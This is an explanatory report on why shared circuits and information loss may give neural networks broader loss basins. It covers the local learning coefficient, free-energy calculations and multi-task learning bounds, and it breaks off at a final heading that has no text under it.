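# Reuse of shared circuits and the breadth of loss basins in neural networks

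## What are loss basins, effective parameters and reused circuits?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training searches for values that make the function fit a set of examples. Usually many different settings fit equally well. Some may handle every kind of input with one shared mechanism, while others use a separate mechanism for each kind. Some researchers argue that a shared solution fixes fewer of the adjustable numbers, so it sits in a larger region of settings that work almost as well, and training is more likely to end there. A related argument makes the same claim about networks that discard information about their inputs. Both arguments use ideas from geometry and statistics, as well as the idea of a circuit, which comes from interpretability, the branch of research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks.

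### Parameters, loss and basins

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a simple network they are the weights and biases of a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate. Each setting of all the parameters is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension per parameter. The loss at a point measures how badly the network with those parameters does on the data, averaged over the examples. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

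Loss can be pictured as height over parameter space. The solution set consists of all the points that reach the minimum loss on the training data, and a loss basin is a connected region around a solution where the loss stays low. The solution set of a large network is rarely a single point, and its points can represent very different functions. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. Fitting the training data perfectly therefore doesn't determine what the network does on other inputs.

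Suppose a two-parameter network multiplies its input x by a and then by b, and is trained to return x unchanged. With suitably scaled inputs, its squared error is (ab − 1)². Every pair whose product is 1 solves the task, including (1, 1) and (2, ½). These solutions form a curve, and the basin around it is a valley with that curve as its floor. By contrast, a network that computes ax₁ + bx₂ and is trained to return x₁ + x₂ has a loss of (a − 1)² + (b − 1)² for independent inputs of unit size. Its basin is a bowl with a single lowest point.

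Curvature is how fast the loss rises along a direction, to second order. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. In the bowl, both eigenvalues are 2. At the point (1, 1) in the valley, they are 4 and 0. The curvature is zero in the direction where a increases and b decreases by the same amount t. Along that straight line, the product ab is 1 − t² and the loss is t⁴, so the line is flat only to second order. The loss stays at exactly zero along the curve ab = 1. A direction is flat in the full sense only if the loss does not rise at all along it.

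If the same network is trained to output zero, the loss becomes a²b², and the solution set is the pair of axes, which cross at the origin. Changing either a or b alone from the origin leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such free directions "interacting". Every entry of the Hessian at the origin is zero, as it would be if neither parameter affected the loss, so curvature alone doesn't reliably show how much the parameters can vary while the loss stays low.

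### Measuring how broad a basin is

A more direct approach is to measure the room itself. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near a solution whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. This volume shrinks as the tolerance ε goes to zero, and the speed at which it shrinks characterises the basin. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a theorem from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which different parameters can give the same function. Near a solution

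V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m a whole number of at least 1. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. In many simple cases m is 1, the logarithmic factor drops out, and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. A lower λ means a broader basin, because less of the volume disappears as the tolerance tightens. If ε falls by a factor of 100, the volume falls by a factor of 10 when λ is ½, and by a factor of only about 3 when λ is ¼.

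Three cases are enough for most of what follows.

- **Quadratic directions.** If the loss is w², the settings within tolerance form an interval from −√ε to √ε. Its length is 2√ε, so λ is ½. With d such parameters the region is a d-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ is d/2.
- **A quartic direction.** If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. At a tolerance of 0.0001 the quadratic loss leaves w free to move by 0.01 either way, and the quartic loss by 0.1.
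- **A parameter without effect.** If the loss does not depend on w, the volume does not shrink at all, and λ is 0.

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, the exponents add. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ has λ = ½ + ¼ = ¾, and a third, idle parameter adds nothing. The valley from the previous examples has λ = ½ because the settings within tolerance form a band around the curve with width proportional to √ε. The valley's bend does not affect its volume. The crossing axes also give λ = ½, but with the logarithmic factor (m = 2), as Levine works out. Half the number of non-zero curvatures is in general only a lower bound on λ. It is exact for the bowl and the valley but too low for the quartic and the cross.

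Curvature enters the formula through the constant c. For a bowl in d dimensions, V(ε) is roughly ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the product of the curvatures. A bowl with a hundredth of the curvature in one direction is ten times as wide in that direction at every tolerance, but the exponent λ is the same. "Broad" can therefore mean either low curvature or a small exponent, and a basin can have one without the other. Unlike curvature, the exponent doesn't depend on the units. Measuring a weight in units ten times as large multiplies its curvature by a hundred, although the network is the same. Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates.

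The drawback of λ is that it is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero, which no real network reaches. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the problem with the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is a small number. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. (The paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4), apparently a slip.) At tolerances well above c⁴, the quartic term dominates and the basin behaves as if λ were ¼, while at tolerances well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates and the exponent is ½. The number of parameters a solution fixes can therefore depend on the tolerance, so Bushnaq and colleagues use a version of λ at a chosen tolerance, though they leave open how to choose it.

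The effective parameter count is 2λ. A quadratic direction counts as one parameter, a quartic direction as half, and one that does not affect the loss as zero. If some of a network's N parameters can vary freely and each of the rest contributes a quadratic term, the effective count is N minus the number of free parameters. The network that multiplies by a and then by b has two parameters but an effective count of one, because the task fixes only their product. Larger networks have similar freedom. In a layer of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. The effective count also depends on the data. A weight attached to an input that is always zero in training is free because it does not affect the training loss, though it may matter later.

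Researchers cannot calculate λ exactly for a large trained network, so they estimate it. Lau and colleagues randomly vary the parameters near the trained solution, with a pull back towards it and towards low loss, and measure the average rise in loss. They then multiply that rise by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples, to get the estimate. They tested the method on deep linear networks (stacks of layers without the nonlinear function) of up to 100 million parameters, for which the true values are known from theory.

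### Why a broader basin gains probability

The reason to expect solutions with low λ comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all parameter settings. After n examples, it multiplies the prior weight of each setting by the probability of the data under that setting. This factor is e^(−nL) if the loss L is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the n examples. Rescaling the resulting weights to sum to one gives the posterior.

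How much of the posterior lies in a given basin? Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n lose nearly all their weight. What remains has a volume of about V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ), and each setting in it has a weight of about e^(−nL), with L now the loss at the bottom of the basin. The free energy of the basin is minus the logarithm of its total weight, and so comes to approximately

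nL + λ log n.

A basin with lower free energy has a larger share of the posterior. When two basins have equal loss, the first term cancels, and the share of the basin with the smaller λ grows relative to the other's as data accumulate. If the λ values are 10 and 12, the broader basin's share is larger by a factor of about n², ignoring constant factors, which is a million at 1,000 examples and a hundred million at 10,000.

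When data are plentiful, breadth decides only between solutions with nearly equal loss, because the first term grows in proportion to n and the second only with its logarithm. If the broader of the two basins has a loss higher by 0.01 per example, it is still favored until there are a little under 1,500 examples. After that, the basin with the lower loss is favored by a growing margin.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of which basin the posterior prefers from the question of when training moves between basins. This separation is right because gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling.

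### Circuits and reuse

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. The term comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which defines a circuit as a set of features (recognisable properties that the network represents) and the weights that connect them. Its examples come from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One family of neurons in InceptionV1 detects curves at different angles, and neurons in the next layer combine their outputs to detect circles and three-dimensional shapes.

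Suppose a language model has to work out the total price of two purchases, the date nine days after the sixth of the month, and the age a 36-year-old woman will reach in nine years. All three require addition. In a network that reuses circuits, the same weights do the addition each time. Other weights, called interface parameters, bring the two numbers to the shared circuit in the right form and turn the result back into a price, a date or an age. In a network with separate circuits, one set of weights adds prices, another adds days and a third adds years. The two networks may give identical answers on every training example, in which case their loss is also identical.

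Reuse in this sense requires the same weights, not just the same method. Two adders in different parts of a network are separate circuits even if they work identically, because changing one doesn't change the other.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports something close to this example in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. To work out which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, and later layers convert the resulting 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Transplanting internal activations between a plain sum and a question about months changes the answer as expected if both use the same adder, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between activations.

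If broad basins favour reuse, training should tend to produce a few general procedures rather than many special-purpose rules. The difference matters most on inputs unlike the training data. A general adder needs only a new interface to handle a new kind of quantity, whereas a rule for prices doesn't help with dates. Levine points out that testing on fresh data from the same source as the training data cannot distinguish two mechanisms that agree on that source, even if they behave differently elsewhere. A low λ doesn't guarantee that the mechanism is the intended one either, since a shortcut that works on all the training data can also have a broad basin.

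## Why would one circuit used on many inputs fix fewer parameters than many separate circuits?

A network with one adder for prices, dates and ages has fewer parameters to get right than a network with three separate adders. The reuse argument has five premises and derives a claim about the breadth of loss basins from this observation.

1. T different tasks all require the same computation, and a circuit for it has k parameters that must take particular values.
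2. A network with one shared circuit fits the training data as well as a network with T separate circuits.
3. The interface parameters that connect each task to the shared circuit are few compared with k.
4. The weights that the other T − 1 circuits would have occupied are free in the shared network, so changing them does not raise the loss.
5. Near both solutions, the loss rises quadratically in every direction that isn't free.

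If the interfaces add nothing to the effective parameter count, that count is k for the shared solution and kT for the separate one. With enough data, a Bayesian learner therefore favours the shared solution. The local learning coefficient describes only the limit of unlimited data, so working out how much data is enough takes a short calculation. That calculation and the variations on it below are original to this report.

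### The cost of each solution

The cost of a solution here means the free energy of its basin, with the loss at the bottom set to zero. Suppose that the prior is a Gaussian of unit width centred on the solution, and that moving one parameter a distance w from its solution value raises the loss by ½cw², where c is the curvature. After n examples, the remaining weight is

∫ (1/√(2π)) · e^(−w²/2) · e^(−ncw²/2) dw = 1/√(1 + nc),

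and the cost of that direction is ½ ln(1 + nc). Costs add across directions, so the total is half the sum of ln(1 + n × curvature). A free direction has zero curvature and costs nothing. The unit is the nat, and an advantage of one nat makes a solution e, or about 2.7, times as probable as its rival.

Let each task supply an equal share of the n examples. A change to a shared parameter affects every example, and its curvature is h. A change to a parameter in a separate circuit affects only one task's examples, and because the loss is an average over all examples, its curvature is h/T. The shared solution therefore has k directions of curvature h, and the separate solution has kT directions of curvature h/T:

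shared cost = (k/2) · ln(1 + nh)

separate cost = (kT/2) · ln(1 + nh/T).

Total curvature, which researchers often use as a measure of sharpness, is kh for both solutions, even though each shared direction is T times as sharp as each separate one. The solutions differ in how many nats it takes to fix their parameters, because that number depends on the logarithm of the curvature in each direction. Doubling the curvature of one direction adds at most 0.35 nats, however sharp it already is, so concentrating the curvature in a few directions takes fewer nats than spreading it over many.

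Bernoulli's inequality makes this precise. For x ≥ 0 and T ≥ 1, (1 + x)^T is at least 1 + Tx. Setting x = nh/T gives

(1 + nh/T)^T ≥ 1 + nh.

Taking logarithms and multiplying by k/2 puts the penalty for separate circuits on the left and the penalty for a shared circuit on the right. The shared penalty is therefore never larger, and the two are equal only when there is a single task or no data.

The advantage of sharing depends heavily on nh. When nh is small, both costs are close to knh/2 and sharing has almost no advantage. When nh is large, the ratio of the costs is roughly T · (1 − ln T/ln nh), which slowly approaches T. For a circuit of k = 10 parameters and T = 20 tasks, the costs are as follows.

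| nh | Shared cost (nats) | Separate cost (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 40.5 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 23.1 | 179 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 34.5 | 393 | 11.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 69.1 | 1,082 | 15.7 |

With h = 1, the row for 1,000 corresponds to 50 examples of each task. There the shared solution leads by 359 nats, which makes it more than 10^155 times as probable. At nh = 1 it leads by only 1.4 nats, a factor of about four. The ratio reaches 18, nine-tenths of its limit, only when nh is around ten trillion. Comparing effective parameter counts, 10 against 200, therefore overstates the advantage at any realistic amount of data, though the advantage can still be enormous.

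### When the interfaces cost more than the circuit saves

So far the tasks have used the shared circuit without any conversion. Now let each task need r interface parameters that separate circuits would not need. Each serves a single task, so its curvature is h/T, and the shared cost becomes

(k/2) · ln(1 + nh) + (rT/2) · ln(1 + nh/T).

This equals the separate cost when

r = k · (1 − 1/ratio),

where the ratio is the one in the last column of the table. At nh = 1,000, one extra interface parameter for each of the 20 tasks costs 39.3 nats in total, and the saving of 359 nats vanishes near r = 9.1. Nine interface parameters per task leave the shared solution ahead by about 5 nats, and ten put it behind by 35. With less data the threshold is lower: at nh = 1 it is only 2.9. With unlimited data it rises to 9.5, which is also the answer from simply counting parameters and setting k + rT equal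 to kT.

The interface for one task must therefore be smaller than the circuit it connects to. An elaborate computation that many tasks can use with little conversion is a good candidate for reuse. For a small computation, building a copy wherever the network needs one may fix fewer parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the later layers that turn 14 into February belong to the interface, since a separate circuit for months could go straight from August to February. Whether reuse saves anything there depends on how many parameters that conversion fixes compared with a second adder.

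Bushnaq and colleagues argue heuristically that interfaces in modular networks may also remove free directions. When two parts of a network exchange no values, the free directions in one part cannot interfere with those in the other, so the network keeps them all. Each value that passes between the parts is a constraint that may remove some of this freedom. The size of the reduction depends on the strength of the connection. For a connecting weight w and a tolerance ε, the reduction is a fraction 1 − 2 ln w/ln ε of its maximum. At a tolerance of 0.0001, a weight of 1 has the full effect, a weight of 0.1 has half, and a weight of 0.01 or less has none. A shared circuit exchanges values with all T of its users, so reuse may remove free directions that isolated circuits would keep. Bushnaq and colleagues make their claim only with all else equal, and their formula assumes that the constraints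 are independent, which they consider unlikely in practice.

### What happens when a premise fails

The shared solution can keep its advantage even if its loss is slightly higher. A loss higher by δ per example reduces the advantage by nδ nats over n examples. With h = 1 and 1,000 examples, the advantage at equal loss is 359 nats, which offsets a difference of up to 0.36 per example. With a million examples it is 1,013 nats, which offsets a difference of only 0.001, so a shared circuit that is slightly worse at each task than a specialised one would lose its advantage.

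The premise that all the tasks need the same computation may be only partly true. Twenty tasks may need overlapping but different computations, and a circuit that serves them all may have to be larger than a circuit for one. *Sharing Knowledge in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this trade-off for networks that learn several control tasks. Adding tasks spreads the shared part over more of them, but that part must also be large enough for them all. In the paper's experiments, the number of features that sufficed for one task was also enough for a reasonable number of tasks. In the calculation above, at nh = 1,000, a shared circuit could have up to 114 parameters, against 10 for each separate circuit, before sharing lost its advantage. The premise also assumes that the architecture lets different tasks use the same weights.

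The assumption that leftover weights are free is harder to satisfy. If two idle weights in series must output zero, at least one of them has to be zero. Their solution set is therefore a pair of crossing axes, and together they still count as one effective parameter. In the example with k = 10 and T = 20, if all 190 leftover weights formed such pairs, the effective count of the shared solution would be 105 instead of 10, which is still well below 200. The weights of a ReLU neuron that is off on every training input come closer to being free, because they can all vary as long as the neuron stays off.

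A large number of nearly unconstrained weights can also offset much of the saving. If each of the 190 leftover weights had a tenth of the curvature of a weight in a separate circuit, together they would add 170 nats at nh = 1,000, nearly half the saving. At a hundredth of that curvature, they would still add 39 nats.

If the loss is not quadratic, the formula no longer holds, and the exact learning coefficient has to replace the count of curved directions. For example, if every copy has quartic directions, sharing still lowers the learning coefficient, but by less per avoided copy than in the quadratic case.

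The calculation also compares one shared basin with one separate basin, although there may be many of each. If a network has 20 interchangeable places for a circuit, there are 20! ways to assign 20 separate circuits to them but only 20 places for a single shared one. This gives the separate solutions, as a group, an advantage of 39 nats. That is small compared with a saving of 359 nats but more than cancels a saving of 1.4 nats, though basins as broad as those at nh = 1 would overlap and make the count unreliable. Bushnaq and colleagues raise the similar possibility that non-modular solutions are so numerous that the one with the lowest loss and the lowest effective count is among them.

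### Weight size and memorisation

A prior centred on zero is more realistic than one centred on the solution, because the solution isn't known in advance. It corresponds to weight decay, the common practice of pulling all weights towards zero during training. With this prior, a tightly fixed parameter adds about half its squared size, in nats, to the information needed to specify the solution. If every circuit parameter has size 1, then at nh = 1,000 this adds 5 nats for the shared solution and 98 nats for the separate one. The shared circuit therefore has a second advantage, its smaller total weight, which does not depend on the breadth of the basin.

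In the online dialogue *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, interpretability researchers Kaarel and Dmitry discuss the argument in terms of weight size. A general circuit uses the same weights to raise the score of the right answer on many data points, whereas a collection of memorising circuits uses separate weights for each point. They agree that this explanation fits small networks trained on modular addition, but they also name gaps, including how several circuits can contribute to an output independently and whether the explanation works without weight decay. Dmitry reports that networks often generalise without it.

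Memorisation is the extreme case of separate circuits, with one circuit for each training example. Dmitry puts the effective dimension of each such circuit at about one and calls this a folklore idea. A parameter that affects one example in n has a curvature of h/n, so its penalty is ½ ln(1 + h) however large n becomes. With h = 1, the penalty for memorising n examples is about 0.35n nats, while the penalty for a general circuit with 100 parameters is 50 ln(1 + n) nats. Memorising has the lower penalty up to about 1,000 examples. Beyond that, the general circuit has the lower penalty, by a margin that grows almost in proportion to the number of examples. A circuit used on many inputs can therefore have many more parameters than any one memorising circuit and still fix fewer than all the memorising circuits combined.

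### The older statistical form of the idea

Learning theorists worked out much the same count in the 1990s in answer to a different question: how many examples does a learner need if it learns several related tasks together? Baxter (1995), in *Learning Model Bias*, studied a network with one shared representation, made of W_R weights, and a small output network of W_O weights for each task. For a fixed accuracy, his upper bound on the number of examples per task is proportional to W_O + W_R/T. The cost of the representation is spread over the tasks, while each task pays for its own output network in full. Compared with learning each task alone, the number of examples per task falls by a factor of about

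(W_O + W_R)/(W_O + W_R/T).

With 20 tasks and a representation of 10 weights, the factor is 7.3 if each task has one output weight and 1.9 if each has ten. The factor in Baxter's formula never falls below one, because a network that learns a task alone also needs an output network. In the reuse calculation, only shared circuits need interface parameters, so sharing can fix more parameters than separate circuits would.

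Baxter tested the idea on functions whose output depends only on the number of ones in a string of ten bits, so the computation they have in common is counting the ones. After training on one such function with 131 examples, the network computed it perfectly, but its representation did not distinguish strings with two, three and four ones, a distinction the function didn't require. When the network was trained instead on 13 functions with 31 examples each, its representation separated the counts completely.

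*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gives the fullest version of the theory. In its model, T tasks share a feature map with W weights that turns an input into q features, and each task computes its output from those features with q + 1 weights of its own. If the weights are bounded and the nonlinear function is smooth enough, the number of examples needed per task grows no faster than q + W/T. The total across all tasks then grows no faster than qT + W, which is proportional to the number of parameters in the whole network. This total matches the effective count k + rT of a shared circuit with interfaces, with W in place of k and q in place of r.

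Baxter also proves a counterpart to the result from Bernoulli's inequality. For any family of functions, his upper bound on the number of examples needed per task never rises as tasks are added, and at best it falls in proportion to 1/T. An upper bound alone can't show that separate learning needs more data, so he also proves a lower bound for networks of threshold units, which output only +1 or −1. The lower bound has the same form, up to constants and logarithmic factors, and with fewer examples than that, any learning algorithm fails on some set of tasks.

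These results count every weight, whether or not it is free. Baxter's bound for performance on new tasks requires a number of training tasks proportional to W. Yet in one experiment he reports, features with several hundred thousand parameters, learned from 400 Japanese characters, were good enough to classify some 2,600 others. He suspects that the bound is loose. A feature map with far fewer effective parameters than weights would also explain why so few tasks were enough, but the experiment did not measure the number of effective parameters.

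Later work also separates the error from estimating the shared representation from the error in the task-specific predictors. In *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (2015), the first vanishes as the number of tasks grows, while the second falls only with more examples per task. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) restates Baxter's guarantee with explicit constants, which are large. For an error tolerance of 0.1, one term alone requires 1,600 examples per task, however many tasks there are. Such bounds are better evidence for how data requirements scale than for how much data a real network needs.

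They also differ from the reuse argument in what they compare. Baxter's network has only one representation, so every task has to use it. The reuse argument is about a network that could use either one shared circuit or many separate ones, and the shared solution is supposed to occupy more of its parameter space. This requires the leftover weights to be free to vary, and Baxter's theorem has no such condition.

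Zakerinia, Ghobadi and Lampert (2025), in *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning*, measured the saving in trained networks. For separate learning, they restricted the weights to a random low-dimensional subspace and looked for the smallest dimension that still gave 90% of normal accuracy. For joint learning, they trained one set of basis vectors shared by all tasks and gave each task its own coefficients for combining them. Multiplying their per-task results by the number of tasks gives the following totals for four sets of tasks.

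| Tasks | Number of tasks | Parameters, separate | Parameters, joint | Task-specific part of joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, shuffled pixels | 30 | 12,000 | 950 | 300 |
| Handwritten digits, permuted labels | 30 | 9,000 | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Tabular data (Folktables) | 60 | 3,000 | 600 | 300 |
| CIFAR-100 images, convolutional network | 100 | 150,000 | 3,600 | 2,000 |

Joint learning needed fewer parameters in every case, by a factor that ranged from less than 2 to more than 40. In the image tasks with the largest saving, over half of the remaining parameters were task-specific, so further savings there would have to come mainly from interfaces with fewer parameters. Zakerinia and colleagues note that the saving depends on the tasks being related. If the tasks have nothing in common, each needs its own basis vector, and the joint scheme uses T more parameters per task than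 separate learning.

Their figures measure how few adjustable numbers suffice when the training method provides for sharing. They don't estimate the local learning coefficient of an ordinarily trained network, because such a network could reach the same accuracy with separate circuits and never use the shorter description.

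## Why would discarding information about the inputs make a basin flat?

The reuse argument counts the parameters that a circuit must fix, but we can also count the constraints that the training inputs impose. Each input constrains the parameters because the network's output on it has to match the label. When several inputs impose the same constraint, a solution fixes fewer parameters. Vivek Hebbar argued in his 2022 post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* that this usually happens because the network has discarded the information that distinguishes those inputs.

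### One gradient for each input

In a network with N parameters, a single output number and n training inputs, the behavioural gradient of an input is the gradient of the output on that input with respect to all N parameters. It points in the direction in parameter space that increases that output fastest, and a small step at right angles to it leaves the output unchanged to first order. Hebbar makes the n behavioural gradients the columns of a matrix G. The rank of G is the number of linearly independent gradients. It is n if no gradient is a linear combination of the others, and 1 if all of them are parallel.

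Hebbar then makes three claims.

1. Consider the set of parameter settings that give the same outputs on all the training inputs. At each point, this set runs at right angles to every behavioural gradient, since otherwise a step along it would change some output.
2. The gradients take up rank(G) of the N dimensions, so the set has dimension at most N − rank(G).
3. At a perfect fit under squared error, the Hessian of the loss has the same rank as G.

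When the network fits the training data perfectly, the set in the first two claims is the solution set. Its dimension is N − n if the gradients are independent, and can exceed N − n only if they are dependent.

The third claim follows from differentiating the loss twice. Write fᵢ for the output on input i, yᵢ for its label and gᵢ for its behavioural gradient. The loss Σ(fᵢ − yᵢ)² has the Hessian

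2 Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + 2 Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ.

At a perfect fit, every fᵢ equals yᵢ, so the second sum is zero and only 2GGᵀ remains. The curvature along a unit vector v is then 2 Σ (gᵢ·v)², which is zero only if v is perpendicular to every gradient.

The network that multiplies its input x by a and then by b has the behavioural gradient (bx, ax). At the solution a = b = 1, this gradient is (1, 1) for the input 1 and (2, 2) for the input 2. The two gradients are parallel, so G has rank 1 even though there are two inputs, and the bound allows a solution set of dimension 1. This matches the actual solution set, the curve ab = 1. With the input 1 alone, 2GGᵀ has eigenvalues 4 and 0, which are the curvatures of the valley in the earlier example.

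### What merging does to the gradients

So far nothing depends on the function being a neural network. Layers enter with Hebbar's definition of information loss: a network loses the information that distinguishes a group of inputs if they produce identical activations at some layer. From that layer on, the network does exactly the same computation for all of them. Their outputs are equal, so a network that fits the data perfectly can merge only inputs with equal labels. Their gradients with respect to all later weights are equal too. (In a network with skip connections, which carry values past a layer, those values must also agree.)

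Suppose that m inputs merge after p parameters. Each input's behavioural gradient has p entries for the earlier parameters, which may differ between inputs, and a block of entries for the later parameters, which is the same for all m. Subtracting one of these gradients from the others cancels the common block, so the differences span at most p dimensions. The subtracted gradient adds at most one more, so the m inputs supply at most p + 1 independent gradients. Hebbar's post states that dependence is certain once m exceeds p, but m must exceed p + 1. For example, the network v(wx + 1) with w = 0 merges all inputs after the single parameter w. Its gradient is (vx, 1), so any two different inputs have independent gradients as long as v isn't zero, and the gradient of a third input must depend on those two.

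Inactive ReLU neurons make the effect much stronger. If every neuron in the merging layer is firmly off for all m inputs, a small change to an earlier weight doesn't turn any of them on, so the part of each gradient that belongs to the earlier weights is zero. All m gradients are then identical and count as one, however many parameters come before the merge.

If 5 of 10 training inputs merge in this way, those 5 supply at most one independent gradient and the others at most 5, so the rank of G is at most 6. In a network with 100 parameters, the solution set can then have dimension 94 instead of 90. It reaches 94 if the 6 distinct gradients are independent, because the inactive neurons stay off under small parameter changes, which keeps the 5 merged outputs equal. If the inputs merged without inactive neurons and 2 parameters came before the merge, the rank would be at most 8. With 4 or more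 parameters before the merge, the merge would not guarantee any reduction in rank.

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) study the same rank in ReLU networks in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, and give an example with seven parameters. The network has one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and an output that also passes through a ReLU. For one range of parameter settings, its graph is level, then bends twice. Five numbers determine such a graph (two bend points, two slopes and the height of the level part), so the set of parameters that give the same function has dimension two. On the level part, both hidden neurons are off. All inputs there have the same behavioural gradient, with a 1 for the output bias and zeros elsewhere, so a thousand of them constrain the parameters no more than one does. For another range of settings, the output neuron is off wherever the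 first hidden neuron is on. The function is zero up to a single bend and rises in a straight line after it. Two numbers determine this function, so the set of parameters that give it has dimension five.

Merging gradients leaves their total curvature unchanged if their lengths stay the same, so "flat" is a slightly misleading word for the result. Squared error averaged over the 10 inputs has the Hessian 2GGᵀ/10, and the total curvature depends only on the lengths of the gradients. Suppose the five gradients in the example each have a squared length of 50. If the network keeps the inputs apart and the gradients are at right angles to one another, they produce five directions with a curvature of 10 each. If the gradients coincide at the same length, they produce one direction with a curvature of 50. The formula for the cost of a solution gives 11.5 nats for the five directions and 3.1 for the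 single one. The second figure is lower because the same curvature is concentrated in fewer directions, as with a shared circuit. Inactive ReLUs also shorten the gradients, and the total curvature falls only when this happens.

### Low rank without information loss

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, explained the argument in a comment using a linear model, in which each training example is a linear equation in the parameters. If 5 of the equations follow from the rest, the solution set gains 5 dimensions and, loosely speaking, 5 data points "didn't matter". A reader in the same thread asked why this was called information loss, arguing that if some data points add no constraint, the data are redundant and no information is missing. The person who replied conceded that the name was a sketchy description of the phenomenon.

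In a linear model, the behavioural gradient of an input is the input itself, so the rank of G depends only on the data and is the same for every solution. In a deeper network, the gradients also depend on the parameters, so two solutions can fit the same data with different ranks. The difference then reflects how each network processes its inputs. The term "redundant constraints" would cover both cases. Information loss is one way a particular network can make its constraints redundant.

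Losing information isn't the only way to get a low-rank G, as Spencer Becker-Kahn, another SERI MATS scholar, suspected. He pointed out that the argument in the post is that information loss leads to low rank, but the heading, "Low rank G indicates information loss", is the converse. Hebbar replied that by "indicates" he meant "strongly suggests", not "proves", and asked for plausible mechanisms that would lower the rank without losing information.

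The two-parameter network turns the inputs 1 and 2 into the activations a and 2a, which differ unless a is zero, yet the gradients for the two inputs are parallel. More generally, when a group of inputs to a ReLU network switches on the same neurons, the output and each entry of the behavioural gradient are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If the inputs have d coordinates, the group can therefore have at most d + 1 independent gradients, even if the network keeps every input in it distinct. For example, a thousand points in the plane that share an activation pattern have at most three. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) proves a more general bound for networks with one output. It uses a matrix with one row per input, which records the active paths through the network and the input values that travel along them. For generic parameters, the number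 of independent behavioural gradients is at most the rank of this matrix.

Shared activation patterns explain part of the effect attributed to merging. Inputs that merge at the first hidden layer have the same neurons on throughout the network, so the bound d + 1 applies to them, which is much tighter than p + 1. For images of 784 pixels and a first layer of 100 neurons, p is 78,500, but the merged images can supply at most 785 independent gradients. The same limit would apply if they shared the pattern without merging. At the first layer, merging mainly adds the case with inactive neurons, where the number of independent gradients drops to one.

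Becker-Kahn also worried that information loss might just be another name for low rank. He argued that a function that fails to distinguish some inputs is constant on them, which is already close to saying that a derivative vanishes. The examples above suggest that the two ideas are separate. Merging concerns how activations vary with the input at fixed parameters, while G describes how outputs vary with the parameters. The network v(wx + 1) at w = 0 merges all its inputs, yet the gradients at two different inputs are still independent. The network abx keeps its inputs distinct, but its gradients are all parallel. Information loss tends to lower the rank, especially when it happens early or through inactive neurons, but information loss and low rank can each occur without the other.

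### From low rank to a larger solution set

The inequality in Hebbar's second claim gives an upper limit on the dimension of the solution set. When all the gradients are independent, the dimension equals this limit, by the submersion theorem. Becker-Kahn's main mathematical objection was that a lower rank raises the limit but doesn't guarantee that the dimension increases to match.

A solution of lower rank can even belong to a smaller solution set. Suppose a network computes (a² + b² + c²)x and its single training input is 1. If the label is 1, the solutions form a sphere, which has dimension 2, and G has rank 1. If the label is 0, the only solution is a = b = c = 0. Every gradient is zero there, so G has rank 0 and the upper limit on the dimension is 3, but the solution set is a single point. The solution of lower rank also has the narrower basin in the limit of small tolerances, as measured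 by the local learning coefficient. Near the origin the loss is the fourth power of the distance, so the volume within a tolerance of ε is proportional to ε^(3/4) and the effective parameter count is 1.5, compared with 1 for the sphere.

The objection doesn't apply to a randomly chosen point in the parameter space of a ReLU network. *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2024) proves that, for fixed inputs, this space divides into finitely many open regions on which the rank of G is constant, apart from a negligible set of exceptions. Inside each region, the parameters that give the same outputs form a set of dimension exactly N − rank(G). But training doesn't choose solutions at random, and it can end at one of the exceptions, for instance when weight decay drives idle weights to zero.

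Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also measured the rank in networks trained on images of handwritten digits and found that it fell during training, while the largest rank attainable with freely chosen inputs stayed close to the number of parameters. So many combinations of parameters had stopped affecting the outputs on these images but could still affect the outputs on other inputs. Both merging and shared activation patterns would have this effect, and the measurement doesn't distinguish between them.

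### Other objections and Hebbar's later verdict

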